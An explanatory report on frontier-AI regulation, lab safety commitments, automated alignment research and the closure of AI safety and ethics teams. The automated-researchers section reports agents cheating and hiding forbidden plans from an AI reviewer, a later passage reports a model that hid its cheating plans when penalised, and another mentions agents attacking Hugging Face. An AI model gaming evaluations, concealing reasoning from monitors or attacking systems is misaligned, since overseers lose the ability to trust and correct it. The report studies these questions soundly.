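The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest rules for general-purpose models on the most capable ones. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The developers must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, lists loss of control over a model among these risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026.

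Three American states have passed similar laws. California's governor signed the first on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties, not all of which apply to every developer. Developers must publish a framework for managing risk, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

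New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk, it will require large developers to publish and follow a framework, file disclosures and report incidents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois governor signed a third law on 6 July 2026. That law also takes effect in January 2027, but large developers have until 1 January 2028 to meet its requirements for a framework and an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

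No other state requires an audit like Illinois's. It will check whether developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year comply with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At its sales rate in the spring of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eleven minutes. But the European Union can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales, which would be about $1.4 billion for a company of Anthropic's size.

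### Why a duty to assess is not a duty to do research

A lab can meet many of these duties without learning anything new about alignment. Suppose it promises in its framework to test every model for deception. It runs a test that someone else designed, finds that the new model misleads users in 2 per cent of cases, reports the figure and releases the model. The lab has produced evidence to support the release, and an auditor can confirm that it kept its promise, but nobody has studied why the model deceives people or whether the test misses other kinds of deception.

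The lab may even have a reason to promise less, because a modest framework is easier to follow. Delaney and colleagues also warned that companies might design tests their models pass easily, and that outside testers might do the same to keep the companies as clients. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the state's bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The state laws are also aimed at disasters. One version of the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that hides $20 million worth of mistakes from its customers would fall far below the damage threshold.

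European law gives labs a stronger reason to do alignment research, because it requires developers to reduce risks as well as assess them. But under both this law and the White House accord, a lab needs the research only where monitoring and restricting its models is not enough.

Legal duties can still lead to research when existing tests give no clear answer. Anthropic has had this problem when assessing the risk from biological weapons. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. This example concerns misuse, but a lab that had to prove its model would not deceive anyone could face the same difficulty.

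### Voluntary policies and the pledge to pause

Before these laws existed, the labs wrote their own policies. Anthropic's first, in September 2023, set capability levels at which the company would need stronger safeguards. It committed Anthropic to pause development if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI's 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

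Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it did so because the capability levels had proved ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

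Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for delays in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic would delay if it had a clear lead and could not make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay if all its competitors with such models could make that case and Anthropic had not matched their precautions. The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, as well as goals for its safety work, which it calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

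A firm pledge makes alignment research more valuable to a lab. Suppose a lab has promised not to release a model until it can show that the model won't sabotage its work, and each month of waiting costs $100 million. Research that ends the wait two months early is worth $200 million. If the lab drops the promise and its managers have only a one-in-ten chance of waiting anyway, the same research is worth $20 million. Anthropic paused some training later in 2026, and OpenAI shelved a model, so the chance of waiting is not zero.

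A commitment can also lead to safety work other than alignment research. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters against misuse, such as requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

### Research on systems more capable than people

Interpretability researchers hope to read a model's intentions from its internal calculations instead of relying on its answers. Delaney and colleagues thought this work could help a lab recruit technical staff, meet future rules on explaining AI decisions and design better models. But few customers would notice it, and success might encourage governments to impose stricter rules. Most of the interpretability papers Delaney and colleagues found came from Anthropic, and they suggested this might reflect the company's values and history more than commercial incentives.

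Some interpretability work is closer to being used as evidence in decisions about whether to release a model. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to use this work to assess how its models behave once those models can greatly speed up AI research. This gives the lab a stronger reason to fund it.

Oversight research is harder to turn into something a lab needs now. RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which they may not be able to do when a model writes a million lines of code or proposes a new scientific theory. In one proposed solution, called debate, two copies of a model argue about an answer and point out each other's errors while a person judges. The judge may be able to follow a dispute over one step even if they could not check the whole answer. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues considered debate too undeveloped to help with products already on sale.

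The 2024 review also named three areas that companies would probably continue to neglect: building models with deliberate faults to study them, designing new kinds of AI that are safe from the start, and studying dangers that arise when AI systems interact. Building faulty models might alarm the public or be used against a company in court. The review found no papers mainly about interaction between AI systems. In July 2026, however, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face, so labs now have an immediate reason to study how agents behave in groups. Commercial incentives can therefore change faster than the 2024 review suggested.

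### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research may also become much cheaper. Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* (March 2026) presented an AI agent that trains other models to flatter users less, show less political bias and resist some attempts to get past their safeguards. The agent's code was published. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether models could help people learn to oversee AI smarter than themselves.

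A larger study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could see each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

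The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score it closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model scored 0.6 before training and 0.9 afterwards, the method closed 75 per cent of the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so the agents had to improve on every test. With two tests, the geometric mean is the square root of the two results multiplied together. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on one test and 20 per cent on the other would score 40 per cent, and a method that made no progress on one of the tests would score zero.

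The top method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

They also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic. But the people had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers did not treat this as a direct comparison.

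An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips it used for training, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that early version scored 65 per cent on a test covering the ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The result covers only those ten problems, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive much more training.

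The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer, which was also an AI model. An agent that tried harder to avoid detection might be more difficult to catch.

### Whether cheaper research protects the team

The August study mostly automated product work, because the agents needed tests of whether a method had succeeded. Long-term research often has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. A lab could then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe.

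Lower costs make individual projects easier to justify. A lab won't spend $1 million to fix a fault if the fix is worth only $400,000 to it, but it will fix the fault if agents can do so for $50,000, even without excess profits.

Alignment researchers' jobs are less secure than the work they do. Suppose an alignment team spends $20 million a year on faults that tests can measure and $10 million on long-term research. If AI agents can do the measurable work for $2 million, the lab saves $18 million. It could use that money to study harder problems, but it could also make its models more capable or return the money to investors.

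Automation reduces the cost of long-term research less when most of that cost is human judgement. Suppose a project on overseeing more capable systems is worth $400,000 to the lab but costs $1 million, $700,000 of which pays experts to check the reasoning. Even if agents did everything else for free, the lab would lose $300,000. A lab that judged its alignment team by measurable results might therefore cut the long-term researchers first, although they would be the hardest to replace with agents.

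## What happened to AI safety and ethics teams that were closed

Since 2020, technology companies have closed several teams working on AI safety or ethics. A company can close a team and keep paying for the same kind of work, so a closure doesn't prove that the company had no use for it. We need to know what happened to the work as well as the people.

Suppose a lab closes an alignment team of thirty that costs $30 million a year. If it lays everyone off and nobody takes over their research, it has decided that the research isn't worth $30 million. If all thirty join the groups that train its models and continue the same research, the lab still spends the $30 million and has only reorganised. This is called embedding. If they join those groups but work on making the models faster instead, the lab employs as many people as before but does less alignment research. Newspapers could report either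 reassignment the same way, saying that the lab disbanded the team and reassigned its staff.

A company can also rename a team or replace its leaders without changing the research. These are the best-known cases:

| Team | Function | Company's finances | People and work | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI (2020–21) | Studying bias and other harms | $40 billion profit in 2020 | Both leaders left, but the team continued | Google: one leader resigned, the other broke security rules. Gebru, one of the leaders: Google fired her over a critical paper |
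| Twitter, machine-learning ethics (2022) | Checking Twitter's algorithms for unfairness | Losing over $4 million a day, according to Elon Musk | Layoffs, and the work apparently stopped | Musk: the losses. A former manager: the company lost its work on transparency |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society (2022–23) | Applying AI principles to product design | About $72 billion profit in the year to June 2023 | Most staff joined product groups, and Microsoft laid off the rest | Microsoft: other staff do this work. A recorded executive: pressure to release products quickly |
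| Meta, Responsible AI (2023) | Finding harms in Meta's AI | $39 billion profit in 2023 | Most staff joined the generative AI group | Meta: bringing them closer to products. Press reports: the team already had little power |
| OpenAI, Superalignment (2023–24) | Controlling AI smarter than people | Losing money, with revenue growing fast | Both leaders left, and others joined other research groups | OpenAI: integrating the work more deeply. Jan Leike, one of the leaders: products came before safety |
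| OpenAI, AGI Readiness (2024) | Advising on preparation for advanced AI | Losing money, but had just raised $6.6 billion | The leader left, and others changed teams | The leader: he wanted to work independently |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (2024–26) | Keeping the company to its mission | Annual revenue of about $24 billion at the end of 2025 | The leader got a new role, and six or seven others changed teams | OpenAI: routine reorganisation. Press commentary: changing priorities |
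| OpenAI, Preparedness (2026, disputed) | Assessing catastrophic risks | Annual revenue of about $40 billion | OpenAI split the work by subject, apparently without layoffs | OpenAI: it did not disband the team. Financial Times: it did |

### Ethics teams at large technology companies

The Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta teams mostly studied how existing products treated people, so they are an imperfect guide to alignment teams. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led the Google team. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. It fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved files out of the company.

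But Google put Marian Croak in charge of its work on responsible AI the same month, and in May it announced plans to double its AI ethics staff to 200. Google was therefore willing to pay for research on AI's harms, even though it had objected to what one of the team's leaders wanted to publish.

The Twitter team is the clearest example of work that stopped. Musk bought the company in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff a week later, including nearly everyone on the ethics team. The team had published some findings that were awkward for Twitter, including that its timeline boosted right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries studied. Twitter paid for this work in 2021 even though it made a loss that year, mainly because of a lawsuit settlement. That loss alone did not end the research, but Musk's takeover brought both large new debts and new managers,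 so we can't tell which mattered more.

Microsoft's team had about thirty people in 2020, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to product groups, and in March 2023 it laid off the remaining seven or so. Platformer obtained a recording of an executive telling the team that senior managers wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly.

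Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. The company counted about 350 people working on responsible AI in 2023 and over 400 in 2024. The share doing so full time rose from just over a third to more than half. Microsoft decided whom to count, so the figures may overstate its effort, but it does not seem to have abandoned the work.

Before Meta moved its Responsible AI team into other groups in November 2023, Business Insider reported that layoffs had left the team a shell and that its staff had to negotiate at length with other groups before they could change anything. If so, the people who moved to the generative AI group may have gained influence.

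### Superalignment and its computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. In December it published an experiment in which a weak model stood in for the human supervisor. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but below its own full capability.

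OpenAI had promised the work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over four years. This amount was fixed, so its share of the company's computing would shrink as the company grew. Suppose a lab has secured 1,000 units and promises 200 of them over four years, or 50 a year. If the lab uses 250 units in the first year and 2,000 in the fourth, the team's share falls from 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

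The pledge also set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could have kept it by providing most of the computing power near the end. But Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to giving it a fifth of the company's computing power. By then Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI did not publish the figures, so outsiders can't check how much the team received.

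OpenAI kept doing alignment research. John Schulman, one of its founders, took over the work and led it until he left for Anthropic in August 2024. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers published a study of a model that planned to cheat in its written reasoning. When they penalised it for such plans, it often kept cheating but stopped writing its plans down. This was useful alignment research, but we can't tell from a few papers whether OpenAI replaced all the long-term work Superalignment had planned.

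### Two advisory teams at OpenAI

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. OpenAI broke up the team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. It moved the team's economists under its chief economist, so at least some of the team's work had an obvious place elsewhere in the company.

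The Mission Alignment team may have done little alignment research, despite its name. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) reports that the team's purpose was to keep OpenAI's models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. But when Sam Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the team, he described the job as working across the company to get its culture and other things right for the company's mission.

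OpenAI closed the team in February 2026 and made Achiam its chief futurist. Panda notes that nobody had revealed where the team's other six or seven members went, so we can't tell whether they continued the same work. Achiam had left the company by August.

### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A merger like this changes who sets the priorities, even if it doesn't end any research.

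The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave responsibility for subjects such as biological risks and hacking to senior staff in existing teams, and that nobody appears to have lost a job.

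OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, different people now lead work on different risks, so the dispute is largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

Dylan Scandinaro, the last leader of OpenAI's Preparedness team, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. OpenAI had created the team partly to anticipate this danger.

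OpenAI also continued to do the kind of assessment that Preparedness was responsible for. In September it gave GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating for hacking, "Critical", and delayed parts of the model's development and release while strengthening safeguards, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a new way to track and stop AI workloads, on its *Safety* page.

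In October 2026, OpenAI brought back Aleksander Madry, a former head of Preparedness, to work on safety with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Madry had led the team until mid-2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning, and he had left the company in May 2026. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI progress had entered "a different regime". His return suggests that OpenAI wanted more senior people working on safety, but it doesn't show whether the reorganisation had left a gap in safety work.

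### Teams that lasted or grew

Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by 37 per cent so far in 2024. That is growth of about 90 per cent in less than two years.

A team can drop some of its research without being closed. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, a popular method for finding patterns in a model's internal calculations. A much simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests. The researchers then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority and moved on to other work. If a separate team had worked only on this method, DeepMind might have closed that team, and newspapers might have reported the closure as a retreat from safety.

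Anthropic expanded its alignment research while it was losing money. It put Leike in charge of a new team working on some of the same problems as Superalignment, such as how to supervise models that are better than people at a task. It still published large alignment studies in 2026, including the August study of automated researchers. There seem to be no public figures for how much its alignment staff has grown.

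Headcounts can also mislead when the whole company is growing. If an alignment team grows from 20 people to 38 while the company grows from 1,000 to 3,000, the team's share of the staff falls from 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. DeepMind's figures don't show whether this happened there.

### Why companies closed these teams

Lack of money explains few of these closures. Google, Microsoft and Meta were making huge profits. OpenAI was not, but ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that its annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026. If each member of the Mission Alignment team cost $1 million a year, about three hours of OpenAI's revenue would have paid for the whole team for a year.

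A company that isn't short of money can still want to save it. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, connects the reported closure to a wider reorganisation. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and managers may have wanted a simpler company to show investors. But if OpenAI kept all the staff and gave them similar work, closing the team saved little money.

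Growth can even make research more expensive. Suppose an experiment on a chip is worth $15,000 to a lab, and the lab could earn $10,000 by using the chip to serve customers instead, so it runs the experiment. If demand rises and the chip could earn $20,000, the lab does better to serve customers, even though it is richer than before. This could explain why OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power while the company's revenue was growing fast.

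Another explanation is that the company had little use for the team's work. The evidence for this has to come from before the closure, because if the closure itself counted as evidence, the explanation would fit every case. Meta's team, for example, reportedly struggled to get anything changed. Microsoft's team warned that an image generator could harm artists, and an employee told Platformer that the company began testing it without the protections the team had proposed. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the concerns. At OpenAI, by contrast, someone had to assess GPT-6 Astra before its release, and this work continued after the reorganisation.

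Product schedules clearly mattered at Microsoft, since an executive told the team so. Leike's complaint suggests that they mattered at OpenAI too, although OpenAI delayed Astra after reorganising Preparedness. The delay also came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when releasing another model on schedule would have been harder to defend.

Some teams closed after losing a senior supporter. Sutskever had joined the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and probably had much less influence afterwards. AGI Readiness closed when Brundage left. But Google's ethics team outlasted both its leaders, and Preparedness continued for two years after Madry moved to other work. Leaders can also leave because of their team's problems, as Leike did after struggling to get computing power.

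No single explanation fits all eight cases. Microsoft and Meta closed teams despite having large excess profits, so excess profit is not enough to protect a team. A company can also fund a team without excess profit, as Anthropic's expansion shows, although its investors had to cover the losses.

Eight cases are too few to tell how much each cause matters, and half of them come from OpenAI. Newspapers are also more likely to report on a team that closes than on one that survives. Suppose technology companies have forty such teams and close eight. If newspapers report all eight closures and mention only two of the survivors, readers will think companies closed 80 per cent of the teams, when they closed 20 per cent. The lists of closures also differ. Panda leaves out AGI Readiness by calling Mission Alignment the second core safety team OpenAI disbanded, but Adnkronos includes it.

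The most useful evidence would be how much each company spent on the same research before and after closing its team. Outsiders can't see those budgets, and the number of papers a company publishes is a poor substitute.

### The case for and against embedding

The main argument for embedding safety researchers is that they can influence a model while engineers are still building it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July merger by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

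Involving safety researchers early can save a lab a lot of money. Suppose a fault costs $2 million to fix during training but causes a $200 million delay if nobody finds it until just before release. If embedding researchers with the engineers raises the chance of finding it early by 5 percentage points, it saves the lab about $10 million on average. Researchers in a separate team may also have trouble getting access to unfinished models, or write reports that the engineers never read.

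Constantin objects that splitting up Preparedness left no single team that sees all the findings about a model. Suppose one group finds that a model is very good at hacking but doesn't worry, because it expects the model to hack only when someone asks. Another group finds that the model sometimes exceeds its instructions, but thinks it can do little damage. Each might approve the release, although their findings together mean that the model might hack without permission. At OpenAI, Jain could combine such findings, since all the specialists report to her. Whether she can do this as well as a dedicated team depends on how much time and staff she has for it.

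Embedded researchers may also lose some independence. A manager who has promised a model by a certain date has a reason to play down a fault that would delay it, and may also decide the researcher's next promotion. Researchers on a separate team report to someone who isn't responsible for meeting that deadline, though some pressure remains because that person still works for the company.

Embedding alignment researchers in product groups also makes it easier to cut research without anyone noticing. If ten researchers are embedded and by the second year each spends 40% of their time on urgent product work, the lab has lost the equivalent of four researchers without laying anyone off. Embedding can help work on the current model, because the researchers sit with the people who need it. Long-term research is much more likely to suffer, because no release depends on it and nobody complains when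 it is late.

Outsiders can provide some of the missing independence because, unlike employees, they don't depend on the lab for a career. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 for what it called mishandling sensitive information, an account the researchers dispute, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

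One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The agreement with Apollo also provides only two person-years of work, so Apollo can check OpenAI's safety claims but can't replace a permanent research team.
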